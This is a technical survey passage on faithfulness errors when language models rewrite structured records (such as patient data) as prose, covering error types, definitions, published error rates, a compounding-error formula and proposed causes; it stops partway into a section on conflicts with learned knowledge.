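# Errors when language models rewrite records as text: failed negation, invented content and self-check audits

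## What happens when a model rewrites a record as text, and what counts as an error?

Data-to-text generation is the task of producing prose from structured data, which comes in the form of records. A record is one row of a table or one object in a database, and it consists of named fields with values, such as a field called "age" with the value 58. Programmers long used templates for this, which are sentences with gaps that a program fills with the values. A large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more of it, can write a paragraph from the record and a short instruction, without a template. The paragraph is usually fluent, but it can still contradict the record, add to it or leave parts of it out.

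Some of this prose is written for people to read. HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide*, a standard for sharing summaries of patients' health data, requires a human-readable text for every section that a summary fills in. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six language models write overviews of restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp listings and reviews, and paid annotators to mark the errors.

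Other prose goes into a predictor, a model that estimates, for example, whether a patient will survive. Medical tables seldom share columns. *MediTab* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used data from seven cancer trials, and in one of the lung cancer tables only one of the 17 column names also appeared in any of the other six tables. A conventional predictor needs the same columns in every row, so it has to be trained afresh on each table. If every row is rewritten as a paragraph, a single language model can learn from all the tables. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to whole health records by turning laboratory values, coded diagnoses and doctors' notes into one sequence of text, so no type of data needs its own encoder (a component that converts one kind of input into numbers).

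### From record to text

The first step is linearisation, which means writing the record out as a string of text that a model can read. The string goes into a prompt with an instruction, such as a request to describe the patient in plain language, and often with a schema definition, which lists all field names, types and explanations. The model generates its text from that prompt. The last step is an audit, which checks the finished text against the record. An audit is a self-check if the model that wrote the text does it, and a cross-check if a different model does. A judge is any model used to score or label model-written text. MediTab, Wang and colleagues' system for predicting patient outcomes, has all of these stages.

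Some systems write the text with fixed templates instead of a model. Cui, Swingle and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings*, filled templates with brain-injury patients' data and used a language model only to turn the resulting paragraphs into numbers. This method cannot introduce an invented drug, but the prose is stiffer and someone has to write a template for every table.

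### One record, two rewritings

The record below belongs to an invented patient in an invented cancer trial. The middle column is the schema definition.

| Field | Type and explanation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| age | numeric: age in years | 58 |
| sex | categorical: sex of the patient | female |
| hypertension | binary: diagnosis of high blood pressure | true |
| diabetes | binary: diagnosis of diabetes | false |
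| penicillin_allergy | binary: allergy to penicillin | null |
| tumour_size | numeric: largest diameter in centimetres | 2.5 |
| positive_nodes | numeric: number of lymph nodes containing cancer | 0 |
| treatment_arm | categorical: drug group in the trial | paclitaxel |

Null means that no value was recorded for a field. A plain linearisation of the row would read: `age: 58; sex: female; hypertension: true; diabetes: false; penicillin_allergy: null; tumour_size: 2.5; positive_nodes: 0; treatment_arm: paclitaxel`.

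A faithful rewriting:

> The patient is a 58-year-old woman in the paclitaxel arm of the trial. Her tumour measures 2.5 cm, and none of her lymph nodes contains cancer. She has high blood pressure. She does not have diabetes. There is no information on whether she is allergic to penicillin.

A faulty one:

> This 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes is in the paclitaxel arm of the trial. Her tumour measures 3.5 cm. She has no allergy to penicillin and takes lisinopril for her blood pressure.

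The second version reads just as well as the first, and it contains five errors.

The diabetes error is a **failed negation**, because the field is false and the text states it as true. The term also covers the reverse, where a true field becomes a denial. People make failed negations too. *LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026), a study of screening for kidney disease, illustrates its two ways of writing out a patient record with a list and a prose version meant to carry the same information. The list contains "History of diabetes: No", but in the prose the patient has diabetes. This slip doesn't measure how models behave, but it shows how easily a "no" gets lost when a field becomes a sentence.

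The penicillin sentence is a **null written as "no"**. Niu and colleagues found this error so often in their restaurant overviews that they gave it its own tag, "due_to_null".

Lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, is **invented content**, a statement that nothing in the record supports. A reader without the record has no reason to doubt it, since many people with high blood pressure take the drug. The tumour size is an **altered value**. Meanings can change as well as numbers. In one of the conversions that Wang and colleagues print, a field named "arms" refers to the treatment groups of a colorectal cancer trial, but the converted text describes an infarction (tissue death from lost blood supply) in the patient's arms.

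The fifth error is an **omission**, which is the hardest to see because it leaves no incorrect sentence to spot. The faulty text leaves out the lymph nodes. Zero positive nodes is a good finding for the patient, but it can look like nothing to report. In a breast cancer conversion in MediTab, the row also lists 0 positive nodes and the text never mentions them.

How an error is classified can depend on what the auditor compares the text with. In another of the MediTab examples, the linearised row contains no cancer drugs, but the text says the patient is on five, including Xeloda and Taxotere. This is invented content if the auditor compares the text with the linearised row. But the original table has a column for each of the five drugs, and Wang and colleagues left binary fields out of the linearisation when their value was false, so the same sentence probably contains five failed negations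 when compared with the table. These printed examples call for some caution, because Wang and colleagues altered patient details before publication, which may have introduced a few mismatches.

### Faithful and true

Faithfulness is a text's agreement with its record, and factuality is its agreement with the world. The two differ whenever the record is wrong. Suppose a clerk mistakenly entered "false" for diabetes in the record of a patient who has the disease. The sentence "she has diabetes" is then true but unfaithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the input has Google founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful.

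MediTab contains the opposite case, in which the text is absurd but faithful to the record. A row from a lung cancer trial gives a former smoker's age as 0.671, presumably because someone had rescaled the numbers, and the generated text says the patient is 0.671 years old. An audit against the record would not flag the age.

Researchers usually call unfaithful text "hallucination", and the most common way to subdivide it comes from work on summaries. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. In one example, the record gives the Pickwick Hotel a moderate price range. Putting the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination, while placing it in San Diego is extrinsic because the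 record has no location. In the faulty patient text, the diabetes and the tumour size are intrinsic errors. The lisinopril is extrinsic, and so is the penicillin sentence if null means "unknown". The missing lymph nodes fit neither class, because both cover only what the text contains. A text that drops half the record can therefore score well in a study that counts hallucinations in this sense.

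Published definitions part ways over true statements that the record lacks. Take a rewriting that adds, correctly, that paclitaxel is a chemotherapy drug.

- For Ji and colleagues this is an extrinsic hallucination, though they allow that such additions can be correct and even useful. They also observe that data-to-text work has very little tolerance for them.
- Niu and colleagues count it as an error, "baseless information", and add the tag "implicit_true" so that users with looser standards can filter it out. Their reason is practical: models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date.
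- Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, move the boundary. They class anything that the input does not support as intrinsic, and keep "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. The chemotherapy remark becomes an intrinsic hallucination that happens to be true.
- On a pure factuality standard there is no error. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a factuality hallucination as a false claim, whatever the input was.

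The strict rule seems right for a patient record. An added explanation of paclitaxel does little harm, but an added "takes lisinopril" could be true or false, and a reader who has only the record can't tell which. Leniency is easier to justify when the text is used to train a predictor, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some hallucinations may help a model interpret a table.

Newer error labels tend to avoid the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) instructs its judge to distinguish incorrect facts, which contradict the data, from facts that are "not checkable". These two labels are close to the original pair, and the paper adds others for misleading and otherwise problematic text. Niu and colleagues divide both conflicts and baseless information into evident and subtle cases. A subtle conflict might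 be a word that implies a different severity.

These differences in definition matter mainly because papers don't always say which one they use. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found that most checked the text against its input. Only seven papers checked against outside knowledge, and for 11 it was unclear what the annotators had compared the text with. One medical paper counted omissions as hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that differences in results between benchmarks partly reflect differences in definition.

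### True, false and not recorded

In practice, a binary field can be true, false or null. For example, a record may show that a patient has high blood pressure (true) and does not have diabetes (false), but not whether she is allergic to penicillin (null). A doctor will ask about the allergy if the text says "not recorded", but may prescribe penicillin without asking if it says "no penicillin allergy".

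Designers of medical data formats have worried for years about confusing "none" with "not known". Version 1.1.0 of HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* had a code for each: "no-known-allergies" for a patient with no known allergy, and "no-allergy-info" where no information was available. The current version replaces those codes with a general clinical vocabulary but keeps the distinction. HL7's *ValueSet data-absent-reason* contains 15 codes for why a value is missing, including one for when somebody asked and the source did not know. For brain scans, Cui and colleagues recorded each finding as present, absent or indeterminate, and their template printed "NOT_REPORTED" where the entry was missing.

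Logicians and database researchers have two standard ways to interpret a missing value. The closed-world reading treats whatever is not stated as false. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) quotes an early formulation from a 1977 workshop in Toulouse, in which one assumes the negation of a simple positive fact if no proof of that fact exists. The open-world reading treats whatever is not stated as unknown. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) state the difference formally in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*. Let $K$ be the set of statements in the database and $K^i$ the ideal set of all true statements about the same subject. The closed-world reading assumes that $K^i \subseteq K$, which means that the database contains every true statement and anything missing from it must be false. The open-world reading does not make this assumption.

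Their example is a small database entry on Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Physics. If asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world reader answers "no" and an open-world reader answers "unknown". The closed-world reader is right in this case, but would also deny that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which the entry omits. The closed-world reading suits a company's list of its own employees, where a missing name means that the person does not work there, but it is a poor fit for a database compiled from the web. Under the open-world reading, the answer can never be "no" unless the database also stores negative statements.

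The local closed-world reading falls between the open-world and closed-world readings, treating a missing value as false only in fields that someone has declared complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), which tests how models reason over incomplete records but does not ask them to write prose, sets out the order of steps. A fact is true if the record states it or if it follows from the record by the given rules. Otherwise, it is false if the record explicitly denies it. Only the remaining facts depend on the reading. In the patient record, the first two steps settle the hypertension and diabetes fields, leaving only the penicillin field. Its value is unknown on the open-world reading, false on the closed-world reading, and false on the local reading only if someone has declared the allergy field complete.

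Whether "she has no allergy to penicillin" is an error depends on how the null is read. Niu and colleagues count this kind of statement as an error. In their restaurant data, a negative normally appears as "False" or "No", so a null ought to mean something else. The same reasoning applies to the patient record, and to any other record that has its own way of writing "no".

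## How often do models get it wrong?

In 2023, most texts that language models wrote from records contained at least one error. Newer models make far fewer errors, at least on short records. The size of the improvement is hard to estimate because studies rarely count errors the same way, and almost none count failed negations separately.

### Early counts

Niu and colleagues picked 1,033 venues at random from the Yelp data for their restaurant overviews. For each venue, the six models received up to three customer reviews and eight fields covering details such as parking, reservations and Wi-Fi, all in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The prompt asked for an objective overview of 100 to 200 words and told the model not to make up information. Each model wrote one overview per venue, and two annotators checked each of the 6,198 texts.

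Niu and colleagues found at least one hallucination in 68.6% of the overviews that models wrote from JSON records. The share was only 28 to 31% when the same models answered questions from web passages or summarised news articles, so writing from a record was much harder, even though these records were small. Niu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to inconsistent handling of the JSON, especially of times and attributes. Across the three tasks, the two annotators agreed on whether a text contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and on the exact passages in 78.8%.

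The 68.6% is an average over two very different groups of models. GPT-3.5 made an error in 26% of its overviews and GPT-4 in 28%, while the four open models (three sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral) made errors in between 84% and 95% of theirs. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the middle-sized Llama 2 did worse than the smallest.

Test data that has been public for years may also be in a model's training data, which would make the model look better than it is. To avoid this, *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) used fresh records downloaded between November 2023 and January 2024. Its test set has 100 records from each of five sources: weather data, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics and Wikidata, a public database of general facts. Three open models, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and GPT-3.5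 wrote a text from each record.

Crowdworkers found errors in 76 to 86% of the open models' texts and in 61% of GPT-3.5's. The number of errors varied greatly with the kind of record. Weather forecasts, the longest texts, had more than eight errors each on average. The short Wikidata descriptions averaged about one unsupported statement and 0.11 contradictions each, which suggests that models tend to add unsupported details when they have little to report. Kasner and Dušek concluded that the models made too many errors for practical use without further training.

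### Newer models on the same records

That verdict no longer holds for better models. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* reran the experiment with GPT-4.1 and newer open models, using model judges to count the errors. The table gives the average number of errors per text.

| Kind of record | GPT-4.1 (judge: GPT-5.1) | Qwen3-32B (judge: GPT-5.1) | Qwen3-32B (judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
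|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata entry | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Ice hockey result | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Weather data | 0.76 | 2.53 | 3.69 |
| Phone specification | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Health statistics | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.60 |

The average number of errors in a weather forecast fell from more than eight to less than one with GPT-4.1. The annotators changed between the two studies, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop. In the Wikidata descriptions, GPT-5.1 found an error in 11% of GPT-4.1's texts and 33% of Qwen3-32B's. All of GPT-4.1's errors there were statements that the record neither confirmed nor contradicted.

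Further training on this kind of task can also help. After training on about 40,000 pairs of facts and text, Qwen3-32B made 0.09 errors per Wikidata description instead of 0.45, and almost none in its hockey reports. But the hockey reports also shrank by nearly half, which left less room for errors. It did slightly worse on phones.

### Short inputs in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026). Its inputs are triples, which are three-part facts such as "Slovakia | number of ministries | 15". A triple carries about as much information as one filled field of a record, so the task is similar to record rewriting. Each of the 2,847 inputs has one to nine triples about Czech or Slovak matters. Some of the facts are true and others are deliberately altered or fictional, but whether they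 were true had very little effect on faithfulness.

Nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) wrote one or a few sentences from every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers. The main judge, the model Kimi K3, scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5, where 5 means the text expresses every fact and adds nothing.

Scores generally rise with model size. The best model was gpt-oss-120b, with 120 billion parameters and an average of 4.96. Gemma 4 31B, about a quarter of the size, averaged 4.94. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest, averaged 3.49. Much of that gap comes from Upper Sorbian. The small models averaged 4.70 in English but 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, while the two large ones averaged 4.97 in English and 4.85 in Upper Sorbian.

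A low score in Upper Sorbian is often weak evidence of factual errors, because the judge also gave the lowest score to texts in the wrong language and to triples copied unchanged. Across all nine models, 36% of the Upper Sorbian texts had a problem of this sort, compared with 0.1% of the English ones. Someone who only needs English text from a small model can expect much better results than the model's overall average.

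The next table shows the share of texts with each type of error across all four languages. Kochelka and colleagues give separate figures for inputs the model took to be true, altered or fictional, so each cell shows the lowest and highest of the three.

| Type of error | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, or triples copied unchanged | 0.6–0.8% | 20.6–34.6% |
| Invented content | 0.6–0.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
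| Relation reversed | 0.4–0.8% | 2.6–2.9% |
| Omission | 0.3–0.5% | 7.1–9.7% |
| Wrong relation between the right things | 0.7–1.3% | 4.1–6.1% |
| Wrong name or value | 0.6–0.7% | 2.1–4.7% |

At most about 4% of the large models' texts contain any of these errors, based on the sum of the columns for those models. The errors can be subtle. For example, Qwen3.5 122B was given a triple with the date on which builders laid the foundation stone of the National Theatre in Prague. It wrote, in Czech, that the foundation stone was laid on that date, but left out the theatre.

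Longer inputs lowered the average score, from 4.53 for a single triple to 4.36 for four to nine triples. The drop was largest in weak models. Qwen3 1.7B fell from 3.69 to 3.25, while gpt-oss-120b scored nearly the same at every length.

All nine models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low. For comparison, Kochelka and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which they describe as proprietary, write texts from all the inputs. It averaged 4.92 overall, about level with the best of the nine, and 4.93 in Upper Sorbian. The study used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only as judges, so it has no figures for them as writers.

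### Long inputs and clinical records

Nine triples is a short record, since a patient row can easily have 40 fields and a hospital record has far more. In *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences*, Osuji, Mille and colleagues (2025) collected 537 inputs of 8 to 69 triples about people and cities. They had six language models, a rule-based program and a human author write texts from these inputs in English, Irish or both. Two model judges scored the texts from 1 to 7.

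The stronger models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B) got only moderately worse as the inputs grew. They were worse at avoiding additions than omissions. Additions were the only measure on which the human author and the rule-based program did as well as these models or better in both languages. The models also wrote longer texts. In English, GPT-4.1 averaged 279 words and Claude 315, compared with 191 for the human author.

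This evidence is encouraging but limited. The judges scored only 21 texts per system in each language, because writing the human versions took more than an hour per input. One of the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had also written some of the texts, and Osuji and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured their own output. The scores also don't show what share of texts contained an error, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how many 40-field records would come out wrong.

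Clinical studies use even longer records, but the task is usually to summarise a hospital stay, so the model has to leave out most of the material. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions in 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays, and in 24 of them both confirmed at least one clinically important omission. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite result. Two clinicians compared 104 summaries with the patients' records, and 97 (93%) counted as clinically accurate.

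The two results are compatible. A summary can be right in everything it states and still leave out a finding that the next doctor needs. Judging a summary as a whole can also miss a small error that checking for individual errors would find.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

Both early studies tested GPT-3.5 and had people mark the errors. Its error rate was 26% in one and 61% in the other. The studies used slightly different versions of the model, but nearly everything else about them differed too, and all the later studies differ in the same ways.

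Reported error rates differ partly because studies use different units. A study may report the share of texts with at least one error, the number of errors per text, or an average score. In the study by Kasner and Dušek, 61% of GPT-3.5's texts had at least one error, and the average was 1.39 errors per text. An average score of 4.9 out of 5 could mean that one text in ten has a minor flaw, or that one in forty is worthless.

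Niu and colleagues found more hallucinations in longer overviews, although the length of the input made almost no difference. A model that writes 300 words where another writes 190 has more chances to make a mistake, even if both have the same error rate per sentence.

Studies also differ in what they count as an error. The judges in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* were told not to count omissions as errors when checking faithfulness, whereas Kochelka and colleagues told theirs to penalise every missing fact. Even small changes to the instructions can change the result. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 mark errors in the same 84 texts with several prompts. It marked 3.4 errors per text without detailed guidelines, 2.4 with them, and 0.8 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

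Finally, the measured error rate depends on the judge. The crowdworkers in Kasner and Dušek's study found errors in 86% of Llama 2's texts, and GPT-4 found them in 94%. In the table of newer models above, Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer errors than GPT-5.1 in Qwen3-32B's phone descriptions but more in its weather forecasts, so neither judge is consistently stricter and a single correction wouldn't reconcile their counts. Kochelka and colleagues ran two judges, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, on the same texts. For the large models, Kimi flagged invented content in less than 1% of texts and DeepSeek in 3 to 11%. Kimi agreed better with human labels, which is a reason to prefer its figures.

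The number of omissions found depends even more on how thoroughly someone looks. The 24 out of 25 summaries in *OmitEHR* comes from clinicians checking a purpose-built program's list of ten candidate omissions per summary. When they worked from a list by a more conventional model judge, both clinicians confirmed an omission in only 12 of the same 25.

### From one field to a whole record

A rate per field can look negligible and still spoil a large share of records. Let $p$ be the chance that the model gets any one field wrong, and $n$ the number of fields. If errors in different fields are independent, the chance that all $n$ fields come out right is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one error is

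$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With an error rate of 0.5% per field and 40 fields, this gives $1-0.995^{40} \approx 0.18$. About 18% of records would contain an error, although the model gets 99.5% of fields right. Other combinations look like this:

| Error rate per field | 8 fields | 40 fields | 100 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 18% | 39% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 33% | 63% |
| 2% | 15% | 55% | 87% |

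By this formula, for 99% of 40-field records to be free of errors, the model can get only about one field in 4,000 wrong.

A model's error rate on short inputs is a poor guide to its error rate on long records. If a model makes an error in 4% of texts written from five facts, then at the same rate per fact it would make at least one error in about 28% of texts written from 40 facts.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification that somewhat overstates the share of faulty records, because errors tend to cluster in records that are confusing throughout. In Kasner and Dušek's study, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.39 errors per text. If those errors had fallen at random, about 75% of texts would have contained at least one, but the annotators found errors in 61%. Clustering does not change the total number of errors. At an error rate of 0.5% per field, a thousand 40-field records would still contain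 about 200 wrong fields.

The formula also leaves out invented content, which doesn't belong to any field. A model could copy all 40 fields correctly and still add a drug that the patient doesn't take. Additions make up much of the stronger models' remaining errors, so the true share of faulty texts from these models could be higher than an estimate based on wrong fields.

### How much of this concerns "no" and "not recorded"?

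Very little of this evidence tests negation or empty fields. Triples normally state what is the case, and a missing fact has no triple, so the inputs of Osuji and colleagues and Kochelka and colleagues offer few chances to lose a "no" and no empty fields to misread. Kochelka and colleagues gave their judge a label for negation errors, but none of the six categories in their breakdown includes it. Weather data, hockey results and health statistics consist mostly of numbers.

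A model can leave out a "no" when it describes a phone's specifications without this being counted as an error. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* includes a phone record with "No" for NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payment, and an empty field for the chipset. The generated description lists the phone's Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS but mentions neither NFC nor the chipset. The instructions for checking faithfulness don't count omissions as errors.

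The restaurant overviews come closest to a direct measurement, since fields there can be true, false or null. Niu and colleagues give an example of a failed negation in which the reservations field is false but the text says the restaurant takes them. About 18% of the passages their annotators marked in the overviews involved nulls. But they don't report how many fields were false or null, so readers can't work out how often the models write a false field as true or a null as "no". The models also date from 2023.

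A benchmark without false fields could greatly underestimate how many records a model gets wrong. Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of false fields but only 0.1% of other fields (both rates are made up for this example). The benchmark would measure the 0.1% rate, which implies errors in about 4% of 40-field records. If 10 of the 40 fields were false, the actual figure would be about 21%.

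## Why do models write things that are not in the record?

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates how likely each token is to come next, given the prompt and the text so far. Those probabilities depend on both the record and what the model learned in training. Many training texts mention lisinopril near high blood pressure, so lisinopril is a likely continuation of "she has high blood pressure and takes" even if the record doesn't mention the drug.

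This explains how a model can invent a drug, but not why it does so for one patient and not for the next hundred. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can contribute to the same sentence. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) repeats a list from Ji and colleagues: mismatched training texts, the design of the model, and the decoding strategy, which is the rule for choosing a token from the probabilities. A rule that picks at random among likely tokens will sometimes pick a bad one. But when Kochelka and colleagues removed this randomness by having every model always take the most likely token, some of the texts still contained invented content.

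### Training texts that contain more than their data

Developers can train a model to write from records by showing it many records, each paired with a reference text to imitate. Source-reference divergence is a mismatch in content between the two. Suppose doctors wrote the reference texts for a cancer trial and often named a patient's blood pressure drug, which they knew from the patient's file but which has no column in the trial table. Training makes each reference text more probable given its record. Because the model can't look up the drug, it can only improve by learning which drugs usually appear in texts about such patients, and naming one. It learns to name a drug as the doctors did, but without knowing what the patient takes.

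Mismatches between records and the texts paired with them are common. The WikiBio dataset pairs 728,321 tables with the first sentence of the matching Wikipedia biography. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) reports that 62% of those sentences contain information that the table lacks. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) reports that in up to 40% of the pairs in a popular restaurant dataset, the text adds or omits information.

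Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in models that are now several generations old. They trained twelve models, the largest of them versions of Llama 2 and OPT with 13 billion parameters, on five datasets of records and texts. For six of the models they then sorted the test items from three datasets into five groups by divergence, which they computed as

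$$\operatorname{div}(s,r)=1-\frac{\operatorname{LCS}(s,r)}{\max(|s|,|r|)}.$$

Here $s$ is the linearised record, $r$ is the reference text, and the bars denote length in words. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Factual consistency fell in all six models as divergence rose, and the larger model in each family did better than the smaller one.

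This is weak evidence that divergent training texts cause additions. Mahapatra and Garain sorted the test items but did not vary the training data, so the outputs for every group came from a model with the same training. The formula compares words, so a faithful paraphrase counts as divergent. Most of the scoring also compared the model's text with the reference text, not the record. If the reference leaves out a restaurant's customer rating, a text that states the rating correctly looks unsupported. Some of the fall probably comes from this scoring method.

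Dušek and colleagues edited the restaurant records to match their texts, then trained small neural networks, of a kind that predates large language models, on the original and the repaired pairs. In one system the error rate fell from 4.27% of fields to 0.12%. But nearly all of the original errors were omissions, and additions affected only 0.14% of fields. Repairing only the added facts reduced additions from 0.40% to 0.05% on a second test set, but both rates are tiny, and a manual check of 100 texts from each version found no additions. The experiment shows more clearly that models learn to skip fields from texts that skip them. Dušek and colleagues say the greater variety of the repaired records may also explain this result.

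The best test of addition comes from *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024). In 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital, two annotators with medical training marked 286 passages that the accompanying hospital notes did not support. The doctors often knew things that the notes left out, so these passages were not necessarily mistakes. Hegselmann and colleagues then trained one copy of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on the original summaries and another on the same summaries without the unsupported passages.

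On 20 new patients, the copy trained on the cleaned texts made 1.55 errors per summary, and the other copy made 2.60. Their summaries were about the same length and missed about the same number of key facts, so the improvement didn't come from writing less.

GPT-4 received five of the summaries as examples in its prompt and no further training. It made 0.70 errors per summary with the original examples, 0.40 with the cleaned ones and 0.45 with no examples. The totals were only 14, 8 and 9 errors, too few to rule out chance. The input was also a doctor's note, not a record. Still, removing unsupported statements from only 100 training texts probably had a real effect on Llama 2, and the same lesson would probably apply to records too.

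Divergence matters most to someone who trains a model on their own pairs of records and texts. It is a less direct explanation for the errors of a general model that gets a record and an instruction, since nobody trained that model on texts about that record.

### Weak grounding in the linearised record

A text is grounded in a record if its content depends on the record and not just on habits from training. In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) suspected that models invent phrases when they write content words without using the source. They trained a model to use the source when needed, and human raters found its biographies more faithful than those of earlier systems.

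In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside newer models for signs of the same problem. They suspect linearisation makes grounding harder. In the sentence "she does not have diabetes", grammar connects the denial to the disease. In `diabetes: false; penicillin_allergy: null`, only punctuation and position show which value belongs to which field.

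When a language model writes a new token, its attention heads, small units that work in parallel, determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. Each head weights those tokens differently. Feed-forward layers then process the collected information, and they also hold much of what the model memorised in training. Li and colleagues propose that attention concentrates on a shortcut to the answer, while the feed-forward layers fail to use the supplied facts and rely on memorised ones instead.

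The experiments by Li and colleagues involve answering questions, not rewriting records. In their main experiment, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered 5,000 questions about films. Each prompt contained about 20 triples, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001", which always included the answer. The researchers labelled an answer as hallucinated if it overlapped too little with the correct one, so the label covers any wrong answer, not just invented ones.

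They defined two measures. **Structural Shortcut Reliance** (SSR) starts from the triples on the shortest path between the question and the correct answer. For a question about when *Conspiracy* came out, that path is a single triple. SSR is the share of attention on the path minus the share on everything else, averaged over all layers, heads and answer tokens. If $a$ is the average share on the path, then

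$$\mathrm{SSR}=a-(1-a)=2a-1.$$

A value of 1 means that all attention goes to the path, and −1 means that none does.

The **Semantic Alignment Score** (SAS) measures how closely the model's internal state matches the supplied facts while it writes the answer:

$$\mathrm{SAS}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{U\in E}\cos(\mathbf{h}_t,\mathbf{g}_U).$$

$T$ is the number of answer tokens, and $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ near the model's last layer. $E$ is the set of facts on and around the path, and $\mathbf{g}_U$ is the model's representation of fact $U$. The cosine is 1 if two of these lists point in the same direction. The formula takes each token's cosine with its closest fact, then averages these values over all tokens. In the patient example, "58" should be close to the age field, and "lisinopril" should have no close match.

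Wrong answers had a higher SSR and a lower SAS on average than correct ones. Li and colleagues then split the answers at the median of each measure and counted the wrong answers in each group. They repeated this for film questions that need two triples and for 2,000 questions about tables.

| Attention on the path (SSR) | Match with the facts (SAS) | Films, one triple | Films, two triples | Tables |
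|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

The group with broad attention and a close match always has the fewest wrong answers, which fits the theory. The other results fit less well. On the simplest film questions, most wrong answers come from the group that relies less on the shortcut. With two triples, attention separates right from wrong answers better than the match with the facts does, although Li and colleagues regard the match as the more dependable signal. Also, a model that gets more than 80% of table questions wrong is weak evidence about why a competent model makes an occasional mistake.

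The differences between the groups are also small. On the simplest questions, SSR averages about 0.75 in the two "high" groups and about 0.70 in the two "low" groups. By the formula above, these values correspond to 88% and 85% of attention on the path. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with whether an answer is right is only 0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS, so SSR accounts for less than 1% of the variation and SAS for about 2%.

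The two measures work much better together. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on them to detect wrong answers to the simplest film questions, and reported an AUC of 0.834 for Llama 2 7B and 0.853 for Qwen2.5 7B. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best of six other methods reached 0.691 and 0.504. At the chosen threshold, the detector still missed 48% of the wrong answers from Llama 2 and 45% of those from Qwen2.5. As defined, SSR also requires the correct answer in advance, because the path leads to it, so the detector can't check answers that aren't already known.

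The general pattern reappeared in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and on harder questions. It could well hold for rewriting too, but these experiments can't show that, because each question has one answer and a short path to it, while a faithful rewriting has to use every field. Li and colleagues also didn't ask the same questions with the facts in ordinary sentences, so we don't know whether linearisation is the cause. A low SAS shows that the model's internal state was far from the supplied facts, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on memorised knowledge instead.

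### Conflict with what the model learned

Records contain mistakes and oddities. If a clerk types 158 for a patient's age, a model could change it to 58 and produce a sentence that is plausible and possibly true, but unfaithful to the record. One might expect models to do this often, since 158 conflicts with what they learned about human ages.

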